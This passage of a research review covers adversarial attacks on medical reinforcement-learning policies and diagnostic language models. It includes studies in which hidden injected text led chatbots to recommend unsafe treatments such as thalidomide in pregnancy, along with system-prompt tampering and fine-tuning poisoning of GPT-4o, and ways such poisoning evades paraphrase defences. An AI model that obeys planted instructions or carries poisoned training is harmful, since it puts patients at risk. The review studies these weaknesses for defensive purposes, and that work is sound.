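The lactate test is more informative, but its rank correlations depend only on the order of the doses, so a policy that raised treatment by a thousandth at each level would also score +1.00. The treatment measure also combines fluid and vasopressor in one number, so it does not support the claim in Ren and Liao's abstract that MedDT cut the vasopressor dose. The guidelines they cite use lactate to guide resuscitation in general and adjust vasopressors to blood pressure, which this test left unchanged.

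Some of the altered records may also be impossible. For example, if average lactate were 2.5 mmol/L with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest level would be −1.5. Ren and Liao measured all percentage changes from the lowest level. At the highest level, a patient could have extremely high lactate while every other measurement stayed the same. They acknowledge that changing one measurement independently of the rest is a simplification.

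The lactate and blood-pressure results come from one training run of each model, the one that best predicted the doctors' doses. Another run of MedDT might show a weaker effect or none, given how much Lu and colleagues' policies varied between seeds. Ren and Liao did not repeat the lactate test on MIMIC-IV.

### Does withdrawal of care explain the falling dose?

Ren and Liao suspect that MedDT learned to cut treatment from records of dying patients. When doctors and families decide that further treatment is futile, they may stop vasopressors and keep the patient comfortable. The database has no label for this decision, so a model may learn that lowering doses as lactate rises is good practice. Ren and Liao call this "toxic mimicry". More generally, according to Zhao, a central problem for RL in acute care is that doctors treat the sickest patients differently for reasons that the record does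 not fully capture.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 past patients had moderately raised lactate and all received a vasopressor dose of 0.7. Another 100 had very high lactate. Doctors gave 60 of them a dose of 1.0 and moved the other 40 to comfort care, with a dose of 0. If a model that minimises squared error cannot tell the 60 from the 40, it predicts their average dose, 0.6. It therefore recommends less for very high lactate than for moderately raised lactate, although the doctors who were trying to save patients with very high lactate gave more.

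The explanation is plausible, but the audits do not establish it. They show that MedDT's dose falls as lactate rises, not which training records caused this. Ren and Liao state that they prepared their data as Komorowski and colleagues did, whose code already removes many suspected comfort-care patients. According to Ji and colleagues, the code excludes anyone who received vasopressors, was off them by the end of the data and died within the next 24 hours. If Ren and Liao kept this step, many of the records they blame were not in their training data, although patients whose doses fell without reaching zero, or who died later, would have remained.

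Lu and colleagues' results raise another doubt, because they suggest that a policy can undertreat the sickest patients without having copied withdrawal of care. In their MIMIC-III data, doctors commonly gave the maximum doses of both treatments to patients with the most severe organ failure. A model that imitated average practice should therefore have learned to treat such patients more, although the pattern for lactate alone could differ. Lu and colleagues' policies, which learned from rewards, rarely gave those patients maximum doses. The researchers suspect that the policies chose treatments rarely seen in the data or failed to adjust for how ill the patients were.

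The test might also have produced part of the effect. MedDT receives the earlier doses, which Ren and Liao left unchanged when they raised lactate. The altered record therefore describes a patient whose lactate was extremely high for a whole day while the doctors did not respond. In real records, that combination might well mean that the doctors had decided to limit treatment. HCT-RL does not receive the earlier doses in this form, so the same alteration gives it a less unusual history.

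The better results of HCT-RL can't be attributed to any one feature, because it differs from MedDT in its inputs, its training and its use of Q-values, and Ren and Liao did not vary these separately. In the imitation part of the training, an error also counts 21 times as much when the doctors gave an active dose as when they gave practically none. This weighting could matter as much as any of the other features, because it pushes the model towards treatment whatever the reason for the missing dose.

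HCT-RL also gives less weight to treatments that were common for patients in a similar condition. Ren and Liao expect this to reduce the influence of withdrawn care, but it only works if withdrawal was the common choice for those patients. If most of them received full treatment, the rule gives the few withdrawals more weight.

HCT-RL may also recommend too much treatment. Lu and colleagues found that policies did so by a wide margin when they lacked the history of past treatment. HCT-RL leaves out earlier doses, although its measurements may partly reflect them. The three audits could not reveal this problem, because none penalises a policy for giving everyone too much as long as the dose rises with the signs of shock. Ren and Liao designed both the audits and the model that passed them, so a test by another team would be valuable.

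Hospital notes sometimes record a move to comfort care, as Ji and colleagues found in the notes of a patient with lung cancer. To test the cause more directly, researchers could remove patients whose notes record this, retrain MedDT several times and repeat the lactate test. If the dose then rose with lactate, Ren and Liao's explanation would be much stronger.

### An attack on radiotherapy planning

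In radiotherapy for prostate cancer, planning software calculates the beams that give the tumour enough radiation while sparing the bladder and rectum. A specialist repeatedly adjusts the software's settings and checks the resulting plan. In *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer*, Abrar, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) trained an RL agent to adjust the settings instead. At each step, it raises or lowers one of nine settings, so it has 18 possible actions.

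The agent observes three curves, one each for the prostate, bladder and rectum, which show how much of the organ receives at least a given dose. Each curve has 100 points, so the observation contains 300 numbers. The reward is the improvement in a plan score that runs from 0 to 9. Abrar and colleagues trained the agent on a single patient and tested it on more than 300 starting plans from other patients. The agent raised the average score from 6.20 to 8.93.

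The agent is an actor-critic system, in which one output (the actor) gives a probability for each action and another (the critic) estimates Q-values. Abrar and colleagues compared it with their earlier deep Q-network, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value. They had full access to both networks and attacked them with FGSM on 30 randomly chosen plans. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

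| Largest change to any input | Actor-critic agent | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 3.3% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 53.3% | 93.3% |

The actor-critic agent was clearly harder to mislead at the two smaller budgets. But with only 30 plans, an observed rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and a rate of 3.3% corresponds to one plan.

Abrar and colleagues describe how an attack affected one plan, which started with a quality score of 3. Without the attack, the deep Q-network lowered the dose limit for the rectum, and the score rose to 4. When the attack changed the input by 0.001, too little to see on the curves, the network chose a different setting and the score fell to 2.26. The actor-critic agent chose the same action with and without the attack, and the score rose to 5 both times.

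One bad step need not lead to a bad treatment, because the system scores the plan after every adjustment and continues until the plan is good enough or the steps run out. If the score is accurate, an attacker who alters only the agent's observation may just delay a good plan. Abrar and colleagues did not test an attack that continued through all the steps, so it is unclear how often the final plan would be poor.

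The altered curves may also be physically impossible. The share of an organ that receives at least 60 units of radiation cannot exceed the share that receives at least 50, so a real curve never rises as the dose increases. FGSM moves neighbouring points up or down independently, which can make the curve rise, and Abrar and colleagues describe no step that prevents this. Checking for rising curves would easily catch some of these attacks, but an attacker who knew about the check could avoid it.

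### Why the actor-critic agent was harder to fool

Randomness during use probably does not explain the actor-critic agent's results, although Abrar and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from its stochastic policy, which draws actions at random according to their probabilities. The probabilities of the agent's top two actions differed by 67 percentage points on average, so the top action's probability averaged at most about 84%. Two random draws would therefore often differ even without an attack. Yet no action changed in 30 attacks at the smallest budget, so Abrar and colleagues must have compared the top-ranked actions, which involves no randomness.

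Experiments on games also show that making a policy stochastic does not by itself protect it from altered inputs. Huang and colleagues' attacks lowered the performance of two kinds of stochastic policy as well as deep Q-networks. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* found that the same method easily fooled an actor-critic agent playing Pong.

A better explanation is that training teaches the actor directly which action to prefer and can make that preference very strong. A Q-network's preference depends on differences in long-term reward, which may be small in planning because the next few steps can often correct a poor adjustment. The Q-network's top two values differed by 7% on average, and even the smallest attack lowered the top value by 19%.

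The narrow gap between the best and second-best action values makes the Q-network easier to mislead, but it cannot fully explain the result, because the same attack changed the preferred action in only 30% of plans. The attack probably lowered the second-best value as well as the best, and the outcome also depends on how differently it affects the two.

The attacks may also have been unequal in strength. Picking the action with the highest Q-value gives FGSM almost no gradient to use, so Abrar and colleagues followed Huang and colleagues in converting the Q-values to probabilities for the attack. For the actor-critic agent, they used the actor's own probabilities. The two gradients come from different quantities, and one may point more accurately toward the nearest wrong action.

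FGSM missed some successful attacks on the Q-network. Its success rate fell from 100% at a budget of 0.01 to 93.3% at 0.1, even though the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does. The gradient at the starting point is probably a poor guide to such a large step. The figures for the actor-critic agent are therefore lower limits too. Abrar and colleagues concede that FGSM may be too weak for a task with several good actions and plan to use stronger attacks.

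Researchers could separate these explanations by training several copies of each agent on the same patients and attacking them all with a search that uses no gradients. If the actor-critic agents were still more robust, their advantage would come from the training or the network, not from a poor gradient.

### Reacting to irrelevant changes and ignoring relevant ones

The Q-network's failure and MedDT's are nearly opposite. The Q-network changed its action in response to a difference in the curves that no planner would notice. In MIMIC-III, MedDT recommended almost the same vasopressor response to low blood pressure whether or not the patient had other signs of shock. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that image-recognition networks had both faults, being too sensitive to irrelevant changes and unresponsive to relevant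 ones. MedDT's response to lactate is a third kind of fault, since it reacted to a relevant change but in the wrong direction.

A test for excessive sensitivity is not enough, because a policy that treats every patient the same would pass it. Suppose such a policy recommends 250 ml of fluid and no vasopressor to every patient at every step. Noise in the creatinine values never changes this dose, so the policy's sensitivity is 0, lower than that of either of Ren and Liao's models. FGSM would fail at every budget, and one could prove that no false reading of any size changes the recommendation.

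The policy gives the same amount of fluid to a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 80 mmHg and a lactate of 1 mmol/L as to one with a pressure of 45 mmHg and a lactate of 8 mmol/L. It gives the second patient no vasopressor, even though that patient is in grave danger. Ren and Liao's other two audits would reveal this problem because the dose doesn't rise with lactate or with falling blood pressure.

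The actor-critic planner improved plans with very different faults, which it could not have done by always choosing the same action. Researchers cannot check a sepsis policy this directly, because they cannot try its doses on past patients. Tests like the lactate audit partly fill this gap, and formal verification, as in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), is another approach.

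Prediction models that learn from labelled records instead of rewards can also be too unresponsive. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models that predict death in intensive care and found that most failed to recognise critical events. According to Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025), some models trained only on patient data missed about 66% of the injuries that could lead to death in hospital.

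Making a model less sensitive to small input changes can also make it miss changes that should alter its answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied networks that read handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, one network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer if each pixel changed by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit was large enough for the researchers to turn one digit into another for human readers, such as a 3 into a 5. The network kept its original answer, as guaranteed, and agreed with people on only 12% of the images altered by hand.

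Training a policy to ignore small changes in a blood test result can also make it ignore real changes in the patient. Septic shock, for example, is defined partly by a lactate above 2 mmol/L. A policy trained to ignore lactate changes of up to 1 mmol/L would resist a forged rise from 1.5 to 2.5, but it would also ignore a genuine one. If it were trained to ignore only smaller changes, it could respond to the genuine rise, but it would then respond to the forged one too. No policy can tell the two apart from the number alone, so it would need other evidence, such as a second blood sample.

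## Conversational diagnostic systems and planted text

A system that talks to patients can look for such evidence itself by asking another question or ordering another test. Developers now build these systems on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They are adaptive, like the questionnaire that Liu attacked, but they use free text instead of fixed answers. This lets a patient describe anything, and it also lets anyone who can add text to the conversation try to steer it.

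### From exam questions to consultations

Medical language models first drew attention by answering exam questions, which supply all the relevant facts, but in a consultation the system has to find them. AMIE, a Google research system, learned to do this by imitating consultations it had held with simulated patients. In blinded tests with people acting as patients, it matched primary care doctors at taking a history and reaching a diagnosis.

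Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) argue in *ResidencyRL* that RL can teach a model when to stop taking a history and how to reach a diagnosis efficiently because it rewards the consultation as a whole, whereas training on individual replies cannot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) separates three parts of the policy that RL can change: what the system asks, when it stops asking, and what it does next.

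Most chat models have already been trained with a different kind of RL, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes them more helpful in general. People compare replies, and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. In its basic form, RLHF treats each reply as a complete episode, in which the user's message is the state, the reply is the only action, and the reward comes at once. Such training does little to reward a dull question whose answer will matter ten turns later. Most attack studies test these general chat models, not policies trained on whole consultations, which limits what the studies can show about RL for diagnosis.

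### Two systems trained by reward

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, trained a system called DiagAgent to order tests. Its state consists of the patient's initial account and all the tests so far, with their results. Its action is either to order another test or to give a diagnosis. A second language model, DiagGym, trained on 114,239 hospital records, produces a plausible result for each test. The reward for a consultation is

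R = r_diag + 0.5 × r_exam + r_turn.

The first term is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. The second compares the tests ordered with a reference list from the patient's record. It is twice the number of tests that appear on both lists, divided by the combined length of the lists. The third is 0.1 if the system finishes within 12 turns and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference list for a patient with appendicitis has three tests, and DiagAgent orders two of them before giving the right diagnosis. The second term is 2 × 2/(2 + 3) = 0.8 and has a weight of 0.5, so the reward is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. A correct guess without any tests would earn 1.1, and a wrong diagnosis after all three tests would earn 0.6.

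DiagAgent was right in 62.7% of 750 simulated cases, compared with 47.6% for the same base model trained only to imitate recorded cases. But DiagGym is given the true diagnosis and generates results to fit it. DiagAgent was therefore not trained on deliberately false results, and its reward has no term for checking suspicious results.

Liévin and colleagues, who work mostly at Google, trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on a wider task, with about 57,000 simulated cases. The system observes the conversation so far and can also open the patient's chart. Each action is either a message to the patient or a formal step, such as submitting a diagnosis, an urgency level or a treatment plan. A consultation can include up to 60 messages and eight formal steps. Another copy of Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient, and Gemini 3.1 Pro grades the result:

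R = 3 × (2D + 3M + C + N + H + S)/9 − penalty.

The letters stand for diagnosis, management, communication, notes, history-taking and style, each scored from 0 to 1. The penalty for technical errors and serious clinical lapses can reach 3. A perfect diagnosis adds only 0.67 points, compared with 1 for a perfect management plan.

Some of the simulated patients hold back facts. In one case, a 33-year-old woman with swollen lips mentions "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the system asks. The pill, lisinopril, is causing the swelling. Other patients may play down the signs of an emergency, blame something harmless and resist going to hospital. At the highest difficulty, they continue to do this even when the system asks directly.

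### Why text has no simple budget

A perturbation budget limits how far an attacker can move an input, but text has no natural measure of distance. "I've had a sore throat since Monday" and "My throat started hurting on Monday" share few words but mean the same thing to a doctor. "I am allergic to penicillin" and "I am not allergic to penicillin" differ by one word, and confusing them could be fatal. An attacker also cannot move a word 5% of the way towards another, the way Liu's attacks apparently moved yes/no answers.

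Researchers therefore usually specify the kind of change rather than its size. Rewording the complaint about the sore throat should not affect the diagnosis. A false detail, such as a fever the patient never had, may reasonably affect it, because a good doctor would consider a reported fever too. If a false detail changes the diagnosis, that is a sign of harm to the patient but not necessarily of a fault in the model.

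Text can also contain instructions, unlike a false glucose value sent to an insulin controller. If a referral letter includes the sentence "Reply in French", a language model might switch languages, because the letter and the developer's instructions both reach it as text. The 2026 review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as supplying input that the model should treat as data but treats as instructions. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction; in an indirect one, the instruction is in something else the model reads, such as a document or web page.

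### Patients who ramble, hide facts or invent them

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested five general models, including three leading ones from early 2026, on 85 cases. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, played the patients from scripts that made them unclear, secretive or untruthful. Each tested model could ask questions for up to 20 turns and then had to name a diagnosis. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses, and its last column also includes DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

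| Patient's behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 82% | 78% | 91% | 79% |
| Incoherent | 81% | 82% | 93% | 81% |
| Withholds facts | 74% | 68% | 76% | 69% |
| Invents or distorts facts | 64% | 55% | 60% | 56% |
| Withholds and invents | 47% | 29% | 53% | 40% |

Incoherent patients did no measurable harm. They talked more and so revealed slightly more information. Giving false information did the most damage and was the only single behaviour that significantly lowered the accuracy of all five models. Models that asked more questions recovered more of the withheld facts, but the extra questions didn't protect them from false information.

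Hiding and inventing information together reduced accuracy more than their separate effects would suggest. Average accuracy was 40%, but would have been about 49% if the two had acted independently. The case of a 59-year-old man with brief attacks of vertigo from a harmless inner-ear problem shows why. All five models diagnosed him correctly when he only exaggerated and contradicted himself, and again when he only withheld information. When he did both, he hid the fact that changing position set off the attacks, and nothing corrected his false account of how long they lasted. Four models diagnosed a temporary blockage of blood flow to the brain.

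Unlike in Liu's experiment, the false answers here reached the model while it was still choosing its questions. One patient had a dangerous reaction to the antipsychotic drug haloperidol but falsely reported a headache and neck pain. Four of the models diagnosed meningitis, and at least two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never asked what drugs the patient took. Claude Opus 4.6 asked and found the cause. The false symptoms may have diverted the other models' questions, although those models might also have failed to ask about drugs with an honest patient.

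Luo and colleagues kept only cases that at least one model had solved with a cooperative patient, which could inflate the starting accuracy. The effect is probably small, since accuracy with incoherent patients was just as high. The consultations also excluded laboratory tests, which in practice could contradict an invented symptom.

An older, smaller model was less robust to ordinary variation. In *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025), GPT-4o-mini became less accurate as simulated patients held back information, then also varied their wording and added noise. Because each behaviour was added to the previous ones, the experiment does not measure the effect of wording alone.

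According to Science-Based Medicine, researchers from Mount Sinai and the Mayo Clinic gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts and found that the models accepted medical misinformation far more often when it was phrased as if a doctor had written it. An earlier Mount Sinai study planted one made-up disease, symptom or test in each of its fictional cases. Patient Safety Learning's *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025) reports that chatbots often repeated the invented term and elaborated on it. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* adds that a one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate lowered the error rate. Such a warning is easy to add, but it probably helps more with a disease that does not exist than with a common symptom the patient does not have.

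### Planted instructions in medical advice

The most direct evidence on prompt injection in medical advice comes from *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 12 scenarios with hidden text meant to make a model recommend unsuitable treatments, ranging from red ginseng for high blood pressure to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Some of the hidden text used details of the patient's case, and some cited invented research.

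The researchers ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the attack, for 216 conversations in total. A program added the hidden text at the third of six turns. The attack counted as successful if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. The models made that recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 others. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made it in every attacked conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku made it in 30 of 36. It refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

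The most dangerous recommendations were about as easy to obtain as the others. Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 conversations at the highest level of harm, but their list of scenarios and the refusals they describe imply 42 of 45. They appear to have swapped the figures for the two highest levels, which hardly changes the result.

At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe advice was still present in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations (69.4%). For opioids, part of this was the models' ordinary behaviour, since the recommendation remained in half of the attacked conversations and in 10 of the 36 without an attack.

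Lee and colleagues then tested three larger models with another method, simulating malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden text to the patient's first message before sending it. The attack led GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to recommend thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. None of the three recommended it without the attack.

These rates of 80% to 100% come from repeating a single scenario, so they show that one attack worked reliably but not what share of attacks would work. Even for that attack, four successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%. All six models date from before 2026. Luo and colleagues tested newer models with untruthful patients but no planted instructions, so their results do not show whether this weakness has lessened.

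The browser attack is also limited as evidence. Code that can change a patient's message can probably change the reply on the screen too, in which case the attacker doesn't need to mislead the model. Indirect injection through a document is more worrying, because the attacker only needs to get the document into the model's input. Lee and colleagues discuss this route but did not test it.

### Altered instructions and altered training

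A model can also give harmful advice because someone tampered with its training. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used summaries of real hospital notes to compare this kind of attack with attacks that alter the model's input.

In the first attack, the researchers left the model unchanged and added malicious text to the instructions, normally hidden from the user, that an application sends with each patient's notes. In the second, a case of data poisoning, they trained the model further on harmful answers and then gave it ordinary instructions. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation for about 200 patients. The "clean" column shows the results after the same amount of extra training on harmless answers.

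| Recommendation | Normal | Altered instructions | Clean extra training | Poisoned extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

Both attacks worked, but different people could carry them out. The first requires altering the instructions, which only someone who controls the application can do, so it mostly tests whether a model follows a dishonest developer's instructions. The second could come from anyone who distributes a modified model for hospitals to install.

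Poisoning is hard to notice from outside the model. On three standard medical question sets, the poisoned copies of GPT-4o scored only 1.4 points lower on average than the clean copies, although one score fell by 6.5 points. A hospital that tested a poisoned model only on such questions might well approve it.

Paraphrasing the prompts offered a partial defence. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this, the attacks' success rate against GPT-4o fell by an average of 33 percentage points for altered instructions and 43 for poisoned training. Against Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, it fell by only 6 and 17 points. An attacker who expects this defence can include paraphrases in the poisoned training data. When the data included them, paraphrasing the prompts lowered the success rate by only about 10 points for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama.

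### Does reinforcement learning make these systems more robust?

No experiment has yet shown that RL in itself makes a conversational diagnostic system more or less robust. The two most relevant results, both from 2026, suggest opposite effects.

Liévin and colleagues found that their RL training raised diagnostic accuracy with adversarial patients from 81% to 88% and cut the rate of missed warning signs by 31%. Blinded clinicians preferred the trained system in 87.6% of 97 cases. The system had practised on adversarial patients, so the gain may come from that practice rather than from RL. A copy trained to imitate good consultations with the same patients might have improved as much. Higher accuracy with adversarial patients could also reflect better diagnosis in general, whereas greater robustness would mean a smaller gap in accuracy between adversarial and cooperative patients.

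Many of these patients hide or play down real symptoms, which persistent questioning can uncover. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that such questioning would help much less when patients invent symptoms.

Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with false test results. In *TrustMed-RL*, they trained a model to interview patients, order tests and diagnose rare diseases. In some cases, they replaced the image the model had ordered with one of the wrong type, such as an X-ray instead of an MRI scan, or of the wrong body part. The safe response was to notice the mismatch and refer the case to a clinician. The table compares the model after imitation training alone with the same model after further RL training.

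| Measure | Imitation only | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 24.7% | 37.1% |
| Wrong type of image noticed | 92.2% | 82.2% |
| Wrong part of the body noticed | 73.3% | 52.6% |
| False alarms on genuine images | 3.9% | 2.2% |

RL made the model better at diagnosis but worse at checking its evidence, even though the training also rewarded it for detecting false images. The drop in false alarms suggests that the model became less likely to question any image, false or genuine. A rough signal-detection calculation attributes a little under half of the decline in detection to this change and the rest to the model being worse at telling false images from genuine ones.

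Zhan and colleagues suspect that their training did not sufficiently distinguish the two kinds of mismatch. They also caution that the two versions order different tests and so encounter different false images. The reward for diagnosis may have contributed. In cases with images, a correct diagnosis earns a tenth of the full credit if the model has obtained no specialist reports on them, and full credit if it has obtained all the reports. This encourages the model to gather evidence, but may also encourage it to accept that evidence.

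In *ProMed* (2025), a model trained by RL to question patients kept almost the same accuracy when a different language model played the patient. This is weak evidence that such systems can handle ordinary differences in wording, but it does not test deception.

Planted instructions remain a separate problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that their attacks exploited the helpfulness that general training gives chat models. That would be a drawback of RLHF, but they did not compare models with and without it. Liévin and colleagues designed their adversarial patients around clinical dangers rather than general prompt injection. To isolate the effect of RL, researchers could train copies of one model on the same simulated patients, some by imitation and some by reward, then test them all on the same false symptoms and planted instructions.

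## Training a policy to withstand false measurements

Most of the policies in the earlier sections learned from observations that nobody had falsified. One remedy is to include false readings in training, so that the policy learns to avoid actions that would be dangerous if a reading were wrong. Researchers developed this idea on video games and simulated robots, where it brought large gains, although stronger attacks later undid some of them. In October 2026, a team applied a version to a cancer treatment policy and measured the result in months without disease progression.

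### An opponent between the patient and the policy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its standard form, the state-adversarial MDP, which adds an opponent to an ordinary MDP. When the patient's true state is s, the opponent shows the policy a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), such as all states within distance ε of s. The policy π then takes action a with probability π(a | ν(s)), but the patient's next state still depends on s.

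The designer looks for the policy with the best result against its own most damaging opponent:

max_π min_ν E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], with ν(s) in B(s) for every state s.

For a fixed policy, the result against that opponent satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) × [R(s, a) + γ × E V(s′)],

where R(s, a) is the expected reward and s′ is the next state. In each true state, the opponent picks the false reading ŝ whose likely actions lead to the least reward, now and later. Zhang and colleagues proved that one can start from any guess for V and apply the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

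Opponents in training do not have to falsify observations. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* describes opponents that act on any part of the MDP. In a robust MDP, for example, the policy receives the true state, but the opponent changes how the patient responds to treatment. The cancer study uses this kind of opponent.

### When the safest policy ignores the reading

Suppose a patient's glucose is either low or high at each step, with equal chances whatever the policy did before. The policy either gives insulin or gives none, and earns these invented rewards:

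| True glucose | Insulin | No insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −10 | 1 |
| High | 1 | 0 |

With accurate readings, the best policy gives insulin only when glucose is high. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if γ is 0.9. An opponent who can swap the two readings makes the same policy give insulin when glucose is low and withhold it when glucose is high. The average reward falls to −5 per step, for a total of −50.

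A policy that never gives insulin earns 0.5 per step on average, for a total of 5, whatever the readings. No policy can do better under this attack. The opponent can show "high" at every step, which makes the reading useless. Giving insulin blindly then gains 1 point half the time and loses 11 the other half.

The cautious policy halves the reward when nobody interferes, so it makes sense only if false readings are common enough. If a random share f of readings is false, the ordinary policy earns 1 − 6f per step, which is less than the cautious policy's 0.5 when f exceeds 1/12, or about 8%. Training against an opponent who can falsify every reading would therefore be a mistake for a sensor that is wrong 1% of the time.

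The best policy can also depend on the patient's initial condition. If the reward is instead 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one, and the opponent can hide the true state completely, always giving insulin is worth 5.5 for a patient who starts high and 4.5 for one who starts low. Never giving it reverses these values. Tossing a coin is worth 5 for both patients, and no policy is best for both.

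Zhang and colleagues proved that such conflicts can arise for policies that react only to the latest reading. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) proves that memory of earlier readings does not always remove them. A designer must therefore specify which mix of starting patients the policy should serve. For a given mix, Kaplowitz and colleagues' algorithm is the first to compute approximately optimal strategies for both sides when both can use the history. They have run it on small games and on the Atari game Freeway, looking 12 steps ahead. These problems are still much smaller than a hospital record with dozens of measurements.

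### From a bound on the loss to a training penalty

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues limited how much a false reading can change the policy's behaviour. They measured the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. If a policy gives insulin with probability 0.80 on the true reading and 0.65 on a false one, the distance is 0.15.

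Let D be the largest such distance over all states and all permitted false readings. Zhang and colleagues' theorem states that, from any starting state,

value without attack − value under the worst attack ≤ α × D,

where α depends on the discount factor and the largest possible reward, R_max, but not on the policy. They gave α as 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found this constant to be wrong and replaced it with 2R_max/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the correction raises α from 182 to 200.

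The bound is loose. With rewards between −1 and 1, the total lies between −10 and 10, so no attack can reduce it by more than 20, and the corrected bound gives no information unless D is below 0.1. In practice, the bound is useful as a guide to training because it shows that a policy whose actions hardly change under attacks within the budget cannot lose much reward.

Zhang and colleagues turned this into a penalty, which they add to the ordinary training loss:

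total loss = ordinary loss + κ × Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of distance(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)).

The weight κ sets how strongly training favors robustness. If the policy draws its dose from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty for one state is (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/(2σ²). For example, if σ is 1 unit of insulin, the true reading s leads to a mean dose of 4 units and the worst permitted reading ŝ leads to 6, the penalty is 2²/2 = 2. For a Q-network, the penalty instead grows when a false reading could raise another action's Q-value above that of the preferred action.

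For each state, training has to find the false reading that changes the policy's output the most. An ordinary gradient search cannot start from the true reading, because the change in output is zero there and so is its gradient. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or calculated an upper limit on how far the network's output could move within the perturbation budget.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the penalty worked better than a simpler method that adds attacked observations to training. An ordinary policy scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest one. Attacking half the training steps produced a policy that scored only 174 even without an attack. Training with the penalty produced a policy that scored 3,523 without an attack and 1,403 under the strongest one. On a simulated humanoid, the penalty raised the score without an attack from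 5,271 to 6,624, so robustness does not always reduce performance.

### Training against an opponent that learns

Penalising every change in behaviour does not fix a policy that is itself unwise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, using a player on a grid whose best actions they stored in a table instead of a neural network. The player reached its goal easily with accurate positions, but repeatedly walked into traps when an opponent reported its position one square off. The failures came from the chosen route, which left no room for error, and not from a neural network's mistakes.

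The policy was trained in turns with an opponent that falsified its observations. First the policy was frozen while the opponent trained by RL, rewarded for lowering the policy's reward. Then the opponent was frozen while the policy trained on the falsified observations, and the cycle was repeated. The opponent needs no access to the policy's parameters, because it can learn from the result of each false observation.

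Memory helps in this kind of training because a false reading that can look normal on its own may clash with earlier readings and actions. The 2021 study found that a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could be more robust than one that uses only the current observation. The learned opponents were also stronger than earlier attacks. They could make a simulated robot run backwards, whereas the earlier attacks had made it stop.

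### Stronger tests and newer methods

Later work showed that some of these policies were less robust than they had seemed. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) attacked each policy with 2,328 learned opponents, each trained with different settings or a different random seed. Earlier studies had typically used between 30 and about 200. The settings that worked best against one policy often failed against another, so testing with only a few opponents could easily miss a policy's weakness.

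The table gives scores for three simulated robots, without an attack and under the strongest attack. The last two rows show methods from two 2026 papers by Andam and colleagues.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (2020) | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Learned opponent (2021) | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| Worst-case estimates from ordinary runs | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
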